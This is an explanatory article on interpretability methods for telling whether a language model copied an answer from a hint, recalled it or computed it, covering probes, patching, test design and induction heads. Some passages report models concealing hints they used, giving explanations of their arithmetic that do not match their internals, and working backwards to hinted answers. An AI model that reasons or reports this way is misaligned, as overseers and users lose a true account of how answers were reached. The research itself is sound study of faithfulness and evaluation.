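# Using model internals to tell copied outputs from computed ones

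## Why a correct answer may not show a skill, and what can be read inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text piece by piece. People mostly judge what it can do by its answers, but it can produce the same correct answer in different ways. The model derives a computed answer from the question's inputs by the steps the task calls for. It takes a copied answer from the prompt, word for word or after a simple change of form. It retrieves a recalled answer whole from its weights, where training stored it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, have developed tools that use the model's internal activity to help distinguish these cases.

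The sum 36 + 59 serves as the example throughout because every step is easy to check, though nobody doubts that current models can add two-digit numbers. The operands are the inputs that the task needs, here 36 and 59. The prompt may also contain a note, which is a statement that gives or suggests an answer (much of the literature says "hint").

| Prompt | Answer if copied | Answer if computed |
|---|---|---|
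| 36+59= | nothing to copy | 95 |
| A colleague got 95. 36+59= | 95 | 95 |
| A colleague got 87. 36+59= | 87 | 95 |
| A colleague got ninety-five. 36+59= | 95 | 95 |

When the note gives the right answer, the output 95 is no evidence of whether the model copied or computed it. This is still true if the note spells the number out in words, though a search of the prompt for the string "95" then finds nothing. Copying and computing lead to different outputs only when the note is wrong.

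Even with the plain prompt, a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it, and a model that computes an answer may not do so as a person would. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examines this sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers found that one path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. They found neither a memorised addition table nor the longhand method with carrying that children learn at school. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a stranger method, in which a small model learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) by using a Fourier transform. Researchers understood this method only after the model had learned it.

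### From an answer to a skill

The difference matters because a skill carries over to new questions. A model that computes 36+59 will probably manage 47+38 as well, but a model's copying 95 from a note is no evidence that it can do any other sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that whether an AI system's good test score predicts good performance in use depends on the mechanism behind the score, which the score does not reveal. According to *The Evaluation Trap* (2026), a benchmark fails as evidence of a capability if a system that lacks the target mechanism can satisfy it. By that standard, asking for 36+59 when a note gives the right answer is a useless test of addition, because a model that could not add would still pass.

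In real tests, a note that gives the answer can greatly raise a model's score. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) placed right and wrong answers after problems that they gave to GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash, both now old models. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, GPT-4o answered 17.5% correctly without a note. Its score rose to 47.9% when the note credited the right answer to a professor, and to 70.8% when the note presented it as restricted data. This roughly fourfold rise is unlikely to mean that GPT-4o had become four times as good at contest mathematics.

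A model's written reasoning may not reveal that it used a hint. In the same experiment, GPT-4o's written steps mentioned these two correct notes in only 4% and 3% of responses. Gemini 2 Flash never mentioned the professor's note on the AIME problems when the note gave the answer plainly, but did so in 78% of responses when the note disguised the answer as an arithmetic expression. Earlier work that *Thought Branches* (2025) cites also found that a hint shifts a model's answers to multiple-choice questions even when the written reasoning never refers to it.

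A model's written reasoning can misdescribe how it reached its answer. When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude how it had added two numbers to get 95, it described the school method of carrying the one, which did not match what they had found inside the model. On a harder problem, with a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards, producing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted result and that a reader would take for a derivation. Someone displaying an impressive output may also have chosen the prompt to produce it, perhaps with a program that searches for a prompt yielding a given output.

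In the worst case, more questions and answers don't help at all. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes two small networks, one with feedback among its units and one without, whose outputs have exactly the same probability distribution when the experimenter reads them. No number of such trials can tell the two apart, yet a recording from a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Copying and adding are easier to separate, because a wrong note leads to different answers. But a model that answers 95 when the note is changed to 87 may have compared the note with its own sum and discarded it, which leaves open whether it copies when the note is right.

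### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network with a regular, layered structure. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or digits. Models differ in where they cut. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), while the Qwen2.5 and Ouro models examined in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) give every digit its own token. Suppose that the model in the example does the same. It then writes 95 in two steps, first 9 and then 5. It predicts the 9 at the position of the last prompt token, "=", so this is the token to follow.

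The model first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the vector's length as hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. At this stage, the vector for "=" contains no information about 36, 59 or any colleague.

The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward network, or MLP (for multilayer perceptron), and each of these adds its output to the vector. The running total is the residual stream. After $L$ layers the vector at a given position is

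$$h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + \dots + (a_L + m_L),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_k$ the summed output of the attention heads in layer $k$, and $m_k$ the output of its MLP. The stream does no processing of its own. Elhage and colleagues liken it to a communication channel: a component in an early layer adds information, which stays there for later components to pick up unless one of them removes it. The numbers that the model holds at a particular layer and position are an activation.

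An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Its output at position $t$ is

$$\sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W\, x_s,$$

where $x_s$ is the residual stream at position $s$ as the layer receives it. The attention weights $A_{t,s}$ are positive, add up to one, and determine how much the head takes from each position. The matrix $W$, which is fixed after training, determines what it takes and in what form it passes this on. So where a head looks and what it moves are separate matters, and a head that attends strongly to the 9 in the note has not necessarily copied a 9. Some heads do specialise in copying, among them induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it.

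The "=" token can get information from the rest of the prompt only through attention heads, which may bring in the digits of the operands, the digits of the note, or both. The sum in the formula runs only over positions up to $t$ because no position can draw on later ones. In the prompts above, the note comes first, so the activations over the note cannot contain information from the addition problem, but those over the operands may already contain information from the note.

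The MLP works on each position separately. It applies a nonlinear function to the vector that the heads have assembled there, so it can produce something that was not in any of the inputs. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division in which attention heads route and combine information across positions, while MLPs often transform it or retrieve stored facts. This is some reason to expect copying and computing to leave different traces. Copying "95" from the note could require little more than heads that move two digits to the right place, while adding requires the model to combine the operands. However, the division is loose, and even copying takes some conversion if the note has "ninety-five" and the model must write digits.

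After the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding) turns the vector at "=" into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts the logits into probabilities and picks the next token from them. With the wrong note in the prompt, the gap between the logits for 9 and 8 is a finer measure than the digit the model outputs. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can approximately divide a logit into the contributions of individual heads and MLPs. After producing the 9, the model appends it to the text and runs again to produce the 5.

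### Reading activations and changing them

Only someone with access to the model's activations can inspect all of this, and outside users of commercial models often lack that access. A researcher who has it can read an activation without changing it, or change it and observe the output. Lincroft and colleagues describe this as the distinction between what a model represents and what it uses.

Researchers usually read a model's activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from them. To look for the sum, a researcher would run the model on several thousand additions, save the activation at "=" after a chosen layer, and label each activation with the last digit of the correct sum. A linear probe then learns a matrix and an offset that convert the activation into ten scores, one per digit, and the researcher tests it on additions not used in training. High accuracy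 on these shows that a classifier can recover the digit from the activation, but not that the model computed the digit or that any later layer uses it.

The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the operands, so a probe may predict it correctly because attention heads copied over those digits, such as a 6 and a 9. Merin found that even an irrelevant number and a colour word leave a trace at the last prompt token. A probe can also fail when the information is present. Merin used minimal pairs, prompts that differ in a single token, to show that a digit from the question was present at that position, but ordinary probes identified it at most 52% of the time, even with 45,000 training questions.

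Ablation is an intervention in which the researcher removes or neutralises part of the model or the prompt and observes how the output changes. Deleting the sentence about the colleague is an ablation of the prompt. Inside the model, the researcher can replace the output of an attention head with zeros or with its average over many texts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes using the average as slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. If the model no longer outputs 95, its original output on that prompt depended on the head. This does not show what the head contributed, which could be the answer itself or only the information that the text is a sum. A network in an unnatural state may also fail for unrelated reasons.

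An ablation that doesn't change the answer is hard to interpret when the prompt offers two routes to that answer. If we remove the heads that copy from the right note, the model may still reach 95 by addition. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of a similar problem within a single route, where normally idle backup heads take over from a damaged one. They add that the backup heads usually restore only part of the lost effect (about 70% in one study), so the logits still change even if the output stays the same.

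Activation patching is more selective. It replaces activations from one run with those from another, and tests whether the output changes. In the running example it could go as follows:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, "26+59=", and save its activations. The answer is 85.
2. Run it on the destination prompt, "36+59=", which differs in one token, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the saved one.
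3. Compare the logits for 8 and 9 with those of the undisturbed run, then repeat for other layers and positions.

Both prompts are additions that contain 59 and call for a two-digit answer, so the patch doesn't change any of those features. If the output shifts from 9 to 8, the patched activation carries at least part of the difference between the prompts, and the rest of the model uses it. The shift doesn't show whether the activation held the finished sum or only the digit 2 before it was added, and it gives no information about components that respond the same way to both prompts.

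The direction of the patch also matters. Moving activations from an intact prompt into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while moving them the other way tests whether they are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. If the note and the sum can each produce 95, corrupting only one leaves the answer unchanged, and each shows its effect only when the researcher restores it to a prompt in which both are corrupted. With the two operands, corrupting either one makes the sum wrong, but if both are corrupted, restoring only one does not correct it.

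## Deciding what counts as copied or computed, and building prompts that separate them

Before looking for copying or computing inside a model, researchers need definitions they can check against observations. The everyday meanings are too loose, because even a model that adds 36 and 59 must first copy the operands' digits to bring them together. It works better to define each route by what the answer depends on, which researchers can test by changing the note, the operands or the wording of the question and seeing which changes the answer follows.

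### Five routes to an answer

A model that copies the note verbatim gives the note's number whatever the operands are. With a note of 95, it answers 95 to both 36+59 and 36+48. Rewording the question doesn't change its output, as long as the model still treats the note as an answer.

An answer copied from a note after a change of form depends on the note just as closely as an exact copy does. The note might contain "ninety-five", or "five less than a hundred", which is the kind of disguise that Marioriyad and colleagues used on Gemini 2 Flash. Turning that phrase into 95 takes a subtraction, so there is no sharp line between converting a note and calculating with it. The answer still counts as copied, because it becomes 94 when the note changes to "six less than a hundred" and stays the same when the operands of the addition in the question change.

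A recalled answer does not depend on the note. When the operands change, the model recalls a different stored answer if it has one and guesses if it doesn't. A paraphrase may fail to bring up the stored answer, and an edit that changes the meaning of a familiar question may still bring up the original answer.

A mixture of rules of thumb combines cues that each narrow down the answer without determining it. For 36+59, one cue might put the sum in the nineties and another might give its last digit as 5, which together leave only 95. The answer depends on the operands, but only as precisely as the cues allow. For 3648+5917, knowing that the sum lies between 9,500 and 9,700 and ends in 5 leaves twenty candidates.

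A computed answer depends on the operands across the whole range of questions the task covers. It doesn't depend on the note, and it depends on the wording only where the wording changes the question's meaning. It must be robust in the sense Yetman (2025) uses in *Representation in large language models*, where behaviour is robust if minor changes in the surrounding conditions, including changes that never actually happen, would not disrupt it.

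Whether an output counts as computed then depends largely on how one reads "the steps the task calls for". Anthropic's account of Claude 3.5 Haiku describes one path for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit, which sounds a lot like rules of thumb. The two paths together are a method of addition, though not one taught in schools, if the estimate of size is always close enough to leave only one candidate with the right last digit. If the estimate is too loose for some operands, the model has rules of thumb that happen to work for 36+59. Addition itself requires only that the last digit of the sum depend on both operands' last digits, and that the digits to its left depend on the operands' other digits and the carry.

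Whether an answer counts as copied or computed doesn't depend on whether it is correct. A model that drops every carry answers 85, which is wrong but still depends systematically on the operands. Yetman gives a similar example of someone who always lines up a map's compass rose the wrong way round and so reliably fails to find the way, but is still using the map.

### Cases that strain the definitions

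A model can copy the operands and still compute the answer, so the digits that Merin found where the answer begins may only be inputs to a calculation. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a task whose prompts contain every piece of the right answer. Each prompt defines four word endings, for instance -or for "big", -il for "small", -um for "one" and -nak for "many". It shows three of the four combinations on invented words, including "zud-or-um" for "one big zud", and the model must then produce the word for "many big wugs". The definitions give "wug-or-nak", while copying the closest example gives "wug-or-um". "Wug-or-nak" is a computed answer because the model has to put the pieces together itself.

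In other tasks, the right answer is one of the operands. If the task is to pick the larger of 36 and 59, the last step has to be a copy, so the question is whether the model chose 59 because it is larger. Changing 59 to 29 tests that.

Written reasoning raises another difficulty, because a model may copy its final answer from a number it wrote a line earlier. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) tested three small models, of one to three billion parameters, on school word problems. Their final answers matched the last number in the working 96–97% of the time, and even wrong answers matched it at least 90% of the time. Liu then took problems the models had solved, kept the intermediate steps, and replaced the answer at the end of the working with a wrong number. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to 7.6%, compared with 39.9% when Liu cut the working off before the answer, leaving no final result to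 copy. In about three quarters of the cases recovered by this cut, only one arithmetic step was missing. The model could often do that step, but had copied the wrong number when one was present.

It would be odd to call all of such a model's ordinary right answers copied, because their content comes from working that the model produced, and Liu makes no claim about how it did so. It makes sense to apply the definitions where the number first appears. If the model writes "36+59=95" and then "Answer: 95", the first 95 is the one to investigate.

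Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, turned this idea into a score. They cut a model's reasoning off at various points, demanded an answer, and checked whether the right number already stood in the visible text. If $a(r)$ is the accuracy when the model sees a fraction $r$ of its reasoning, and $g(r)$ is the share of those correct answers whose number it has already written, the score is

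$$\int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1-g(r)\bigr)\,dr .$$

The score counts only answers that the model gives before they appear in its written working. A seven-billion-parameter model working in English scored 0.38 on school problems and 0.03 on competition problems. An answer that hasn't yet appeared in the working can't be copied verbatim from it, but it could be recalled rather than computed, and the same researchers report that the models had partly memorised the problems.

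The note may also prompt the model to check it. Suppose the model reads the note of 95, adds the operands, finds that its sum matches the note and writes 95. It has done the sum, even if the digits it prints come from the note. The answer seems to count as computed if a failed check would have changed it. Wrong notes can test this, but several kinds are needed because a model may check only part of the answer. A note of 87 has both digits wrong, 75 has only the first digit wrong, and 94 is off by one. A model that rejects 87 but accepts 75 has probably checked only the last digit.

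Answering a factual question takes recall, since nobody can work out the capital of Australia from the words in the question. The relevant contrast is therefore between an answer copied from the prompt and one recalled from the weights. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) shifted models between the two using steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Inducing copying was easier and worked from different places in the input, while restoring recall was more fragile. A correct answer is therefore also weak evidence that the model knows the fact when the prompt includes a note giving that answer.

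Even arithmetic involves some recall. A person who adds 36 and 59 on paper remembers that 6 and 9 make 15, but that is only one step in working out the answer. Someone who already remembers that the answer is 95 can skip all the steps.

### Whether the inner process matters to ability

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to anything one might say. Applied to addition, that view would make all these distinctions pointless, because a model that always gave the right sum could add, and how it did so would interest only engineers.

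Block's counterexample is a machine that stores every sensible conversation people could type in an hour. A large team of programmers wrote them all in advance. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the interrogator replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. It responds sensibly to everything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If that is right, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a doctrine Block calls psychologism. Many courses on the philosophy of AI begin from this position, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), by Millière and Buckner.

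The machine corresponds to recall. Another of Block's examples corresponds to copying. A man named Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so Jones's performance is no evidence that he is any good at chess. Block still allows that Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could be intelligent. His argument rules out at least one kind of process as intelligent and leaves the rest open.

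Block says his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, not that anyone could build it. He puts the number of stored conversations at perhaps $10^{1500}$, more than the number of particles in the universe. The size of such a table is useful, though, for testing actual models. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) stresses that the resources the table needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Tables of sums grow in the same way as the numbers get longer. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, which a language model could easily store, but about $8 \times 10^{19}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than any model has parameters. If a model reliably adds ten-digit numbers drawn at random, we can tell without examining its internals that it isn't recalling whole answers. Block would point out that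 this is still a conclusion about its internal processing, as he does against critics who amend the behavioural definition to exclude methods that need exponentially growing resources.

Ben-Yami disputes the argument in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005). He agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but holds that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its inner process. He compares the machine to a man who woos someone with romantic verse that another person whispers to him. We can discount the suitor's eloquence without examining his brain only because we know about the whisperer. With a language model and a note, we are still trying to find out whether the words came from the note. Ben-Yami's view fits the question of skill better, since further questions will expose a table of sums that stops at two digits.

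The distinction between competence and performance comes from linguistics. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how well a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats in an exam performs well without competence. Similarly, a table of memorised sums wouldn't make a model competent at addition, because the model couldn't apply it to new cases. A general algorithm for addition could make the model competent, even if no human uses that algorithm.

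Conversely, a model can give a wrong answer even though it is able to compute the right one. Millière and Rathkopf cite small networks that had already learned a general method for modular addition but still did badly on new problems, because memorised answers interfered until further training removed them. A wrong note may interfere in a similar way. An answer of 87 shows that the model copies under those conditions, but the model may still be able to add, as is the case with Liu's small models.

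Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, go further and treat certain internal structures as positive evidence of understanding. They rank highest a compact circuit that replaces many memorised facts with one principle. As an example, they cite networks that first memorise their training examples and then, after long training, abruptly begin to solve new ones, usually while becoming simpler inside. A single model can still hold memorised fragments and shallow heuristics alongside general circuits, so Beckmann and Queloz ask which of these the model uses in a given task. Finding an addition circuit somewhere in a model therefore doesn't establish that the model used it to answer 95 to a particular 36+59 prompt.

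Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, are sceptical of starting with model internals. They argue that current internal methods are too coarse to tell whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions. A probe might find a state that tracks whether a statement is true, but it can't show whether the model believes the statement or merely accepts it for the purpose at hand. Telling these apart requires varying the stakes and the evidence and watching what the model does. They borrow an example from neuroscience, that no one would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation.

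Copying and adding are much simpler notions than belief, and the behaviour that separates them is easier to specify, so the scepticism applies only partly here. But the order of work that Friedman and Duede recommend is still sound. A component that raises the logit for 9 could be copying a digit from the note or contributing part of a sum. Its label has to come from how it behaves across prompts that separate copying from adding, so we have to build those prompts first.

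### Varying the note and the operands independently

Correct notes alone cannot separate copying from computing, so the test set needs a crossed design, which pairs each set of operands with each kind of note. The table gives the answer each of the five routes would produce. It assumes that the rules of thumb are the two described above, rough size and last digit, and that the model memorized the answers to two-digit sums in training but not the answers to longer ones.

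| Prompt | Verbatim copy | Copy after a change of form | Recall | Rules of thumb | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36+59= | nothing to copy | nothing to copy | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| A colleague got 95. 36+59= | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| A colleague got 87. 36+59= | 87 | 87 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| A colleague got eighty-seven. 36+59= | eighty-seven | 87 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| A colleague got 95. 36+48= | 95 | 95 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
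| A colleague got 95. 3648+5917= | 95 | 95 | a guess | about 9,600, ending in 5 | 9565 |
| In base 12, 36+59= | nothing to copy | nothing to copy | 95 | 95 | 93 |

Changing the note separates the two kinds of copying from everything else. The researcher has to change the question to separate recall, rules of thumb and computation from one another.

The researcher should draw wrong notes at random. If every wrong note is eight less than the true sum, an answer of 87 when the sum is 95 could come from copying the note or from a model that has learned to subtract eight. It also helps to choose notes whose first digit differs from that of the sum. A note of 97 has the same first token as 95, so copying and computing give different outputs only at the second token. It is best to avoid notes that repeat an operand, because a model that answers 59 could then have copied it from either the note or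 the problem. Using 200 pairs of operands, six kinds of note and three wordings gives 3,600 prompts, which take little compute to run on a model of almost any size.

The wording of the note needs as much care as the number in it. Liu put a wrong number after a model's working and varied only the phrase around it. Qwen2.5-1.5B copied the number 89% of the time after "the answer is", 45% when it stood alone, and 21% after "Note:". For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 88%, 26% and 34%. These are very small models, and Liu found that models of seven to eight billion parameters reject planted numbers more often. Still, a lack of copying with one phrasing is weak evidence about others. A sentence in which 87 is plainly not an answer ("A colleague is 87 years old") makes a good control, because any effect it shares with the real note does not come from the model taking the note as an answer.

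Two kinds of edit to a prompt such as "36+59" can help show whether a model has memorised the answer. One is to reword the question without changing its meaning, as in "What do you get if you add fifty-nine to thirty-six?" A model that computes should still reach 95, while one that has stored the answer under a particular string may miss it. The other is to keep "36+59" but specify that the numbers are in base 12. A carry is then worth twelve, so 6 and 9 make one twelve and 3, and the sum is 93. An answer of 95 suggests that the model has recalled the answer it associates with the familiar string. Neither edit is conclusive alone, because the model may have memorised the answer under many wordings, or memorised the answer to the altered question as well. Unusual operands are therefore a better test than well-known ones.

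A model can also fail the second kind of edit for reasons unrelated to memory. Millière and Rathkopf recount a dispute over letter puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Language models did well on these but worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One group took this as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the shuffled version required counting positions, which the models of the time did badly. Similarly, a model that can add may not know base 12. A few easy questions in base 12 would show whether it does, and the altered sum is informative only if the model answers them correctly.

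For scoring, Yang and colleagues compare the probabilities of the two answers that matter, and their measure transfers directly. With a note of 87,

$$m = \log p(95) - \log p(87), \qquad P(\text{copy}) = \frac{p(87)}{p(87)+p(95)} .$$

A positive $m$ means the model favours the computed answer. The measure detects a pull towards the note even when the model still writes 95. On the word-ending task, six of 17 models put at least 70% of the combined probability on the copied answer, eight put at most 30% on it, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the split, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B combined the endings correctly.

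The measure compares only two candidates, and a model can prefer the right answer to the copied one without being able to produce it. Yang and colleagues tracked OLMo-2-7B through training and found that the word for the requested value began to influence its choice more than the ending in the closest example did between 336 and 630 billion tokens. The model's accuracy among the four possible combinations didn't pass chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it couldn't write the right form unaided until about 3.6 trillion. A low $P(\text{copy})$ is therefore evidence against copying but only weak evidence of skill, so a test should also record what the model writes.

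### When the note and the sum agree

The crossed design works because it makes the routes give different answers. Often, though, the case of interest is one where they give the same answer, because the note is correct and the model can add. Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes and each would have been enough alone. In the standard usage, as *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes it, none of these causes is necessary for the effect.

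This is a problem for any method that removes something and looks for a change. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) writes that most causal work in interpretability relies on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which one event depends on another if it would not have happened without it. Here, removing either source alone leaves the answer unchanged, so someone who used that test on each source in turn would conclude that neither produced the answer.

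Measuring logits instead of looking only at the final answer helps in some cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit for 9 minus the logit for 8 is −1 when the model has neither source, and that the note adds 4 to this gap and the addition adds 5. The gap is then 8 with both sources, 4 without the note and 3 without the addition. The model still outputs 9 when either source is removed, but the smaller gap shows that each one contributed.

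The logits are less helpful if one route is inactive while the other is working, which philosophers call preemption. Suppose the addition contributes nothing when there is a note to copy. With both sources present, the gap is 3, all of it from the note. When the researcher deletes the note, the addition becomes active and the gap rises to 4. The note then appears to be a slight hindrance, although the model had copied its answer from it. Liu's results are consistent with preemption, since arithmetic that the models could do had no visible effect while there was a number to copy. Liu leaves open whether copying suppresses the arithmetic or merely outweighs it.

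Four prompts can help to tell these situations apart: one with both sources, one without the note, one that keeps the note but hides an operand, and one with neither source. If $g$ is the logit gap, the interaction is

$$I = g_{\text{both}} - g_{\text{sum only}} - g_{\text{note only}} + g_{\text{neither}} .$$

In the first example this is 8 − 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, because the two contributions add up. In the second it is 3 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −5. A negative value shows that the sources contribute less together than they would separately, but not which source's contribution shrank. Preemption is not the only explanation, because a transformer's layers are nonlinear and an effect can level off. Hiding an operand also makes the question strange, which may change how the model treats the note.

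Researchers can't establish what an answer depends on by testing each causal link separately and then joining the links up. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down, ducks and survives. The hiker survived because of ducking, and ducked because of the boulder, but would have survived without any boulder. Similarly, a note can lead the model to check the sum, and the check produces 95, but without the note the model would have added anyway and reached 95. Each link holds, yet the answer doesn't depend on the note.

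### What deleting the note can settle

To find out whether the model can add, a researcher can delete the note and ask again, preferably with new operands and longer numbers, without examining the model's activations. GPT-4o's score on the AIME problems without a note was a better measure of its mathematical ability than any analysis of how it scored so much higher with one.

Deletion needs a control, because removing or adding a sentence can affect a model for reasons unrelated to its content. When Liu added text without any number at the end of otherwise correct working, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell from 100% to 78%, while Llama-3.2-1B's barely changed. Comparing the effect of deleting the note with the effect of replacing it with a neutral sentence of similar length shows how much of a change comes from the disturbance. On the word-ending task, Yang and colleagues found that removing the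 closest example specifically weakened the copied answer, while removing unrelated lines had little effect.

Comparing answers with and without the note can also show that the note changed an answer. Anthropic used this method to study whether reasoning models admit to using hints. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered D to a multiple-choice question, then switched to C when the researchers added a hint pointing to C. On average, Claude mentioned the hints it had used in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. If Claude had chosen C both times, the comparison would have shown that Claude didn't need the hint, but not whether Claude had used it.

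Internal evidence is indispensable in that remaining case, where the prompt contained the right answer, the model gave it, and someone wants to know how the model produced that particular output. Rerunning the prompt without the note can't settle this, because the model may produce the answer differently the second time. The same difficulty arises when the question has no fresh versions, as with a single famous problem, or when nobody knows which part of a long prompt revealed the answer. Some researchers have trained probes to recognise answers that follow a hint, and others look for intermediate values that the model would need only if it were doing the sum. For 36+59, one such value is the carry from 6+9, which a model doesn't need in order to copy 95.

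## Finding attention heads that copy from the prompt

A model can copy 95 from a note only if attention heads move it to the "=" position, since nothing else moves information between positions. So it makes sense to look for copying heads before looking for signs that the model computed a sum. The most studied type is the induction head, which continues a sequence of the form A B … A with B, whatever the tokens A and B are.

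### How an induction head works

The prompt "36+59=95. 36+59=" contains this pattern, where A is "=" and B is the 9 after the first "=". To continue the pattern, the model has to find the earlier "=" and copy the token just after it, which requires two heads in different layers.

A head's attention weights depend on how well pairs of vectors match. From the residual stream, the head computes a query at the current position $t$ and a key at every position $s$ up to and including $t$. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the weights are

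$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s)}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_u)}, \qquad q_t = W_Q x_t, \quad k_s = W_K x_s .$$

A key that matches the query well gets a large share of the attention. At the start, though, the stream at the first answer digit contains only "9" and perhaps its place in the text, and the stream at the last "=" contains only "=" and its place. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, point out that two such positions share no information, so a single layer can't connect them. The circuit solves this in three steps:

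1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The stream at the first answer digit now contains both "9" and "preceded by =".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its query at the last "=" from the current token, and its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. The query for "=" matches the key for "preceded by =", so most of the attention goes to the 9.
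3. The induction head passes on the token it attends to, which is the 9, and the unembedding turns this into a higher logit for 9.

Muşat and colleagues trained a two-layer model without MLPs to look up labels in a list, and found these steps in its weight matrices. In a simplified version of the model, three adjustable numbers, one per step, were enough for an induction head to form. Other circuits can produce the same behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of one in GPT-2, in which the earlier head passes on the position of the previous "=" and the induction head attends to the token after it.

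After writing the 9, the model must produce the 5. The token 9 has already appeared three times. Two of these are at the end of 59, followed by "=", and one is in the earlier answer, followed by 5. A head that matches only the current token would divide its attention among all three. Some induction heads also match the tokens before it, and since "=9" has occurred only once before, they can pick out the 9 in the earlier answer.

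The note used so far, "A colleague got 95. 36+59=", doesn't contain the pattern because no "=" comes before the 9. A head that matches exact tokens therefore has no match when the model predicts the first digit. If the model copies that digit, it must be using heads that match something more abstract, such as the fact that a result belongs in both places. A search that finds no induction head active on this note may find one if the note contains "36+59=95" instead.

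### Scoring heads on repeated random tokens

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behavior on a sequence of random tokens that appears twice in a row. The tokens are random so that the model can't use its knowledge of language to predict them. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying).

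The usual induction score measures only prefix matching. For a sequence of $L$ tokens that appears twice, it is

$$S = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} A_{L+i,\; i+1},$$

which is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use sequences of 50 tokens and average the score over 1,000 of them.

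The example calculation uses a four-token sequence repeated once, "tin 7 of red tin 7 of red". The second "tin" is at position 5, and the token that followed the first "tin" is the 7 at position 2. The table gives invented weights for an induction head and calculated weights for a head that attends equally to every position available to it.

| Token in the second copy | Where an induction head should attend | Induction head | Even attention |
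|---|---|---|---|
| tin (position 5) | 7 (position 2) | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 7 (position 6) | of (position 3) | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| of (position 7) | red (position 4) | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| red (position 8) | tin (position 5) | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Score | | 0.70 | 0.16 |

With 50 tokens instead of four, the head with even attention scores only about 0.014, so longer sequences separate the two much better. A previous-token head scores zero on either, although the circuit depends on it.

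Researchers have not agreed on a score above which a head counts as an induction head, so the number of induction heads in a model depends partly on the convention used. Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2% of heads in each model, while Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, count every head that scores above 0.3.

A high prefix-matching score also doesn't establish that a head copies. Olsson and colleagues measured prefix matching and copying for several heads in a model with 13 billion parameters. One head that repeated text literally scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. Another scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, this second head attended to the word in an earlier language that corresponded to the next word. The researchers guess that later layers have to process its output further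 before it becomes a word in the new language.

### How much induction heads explain

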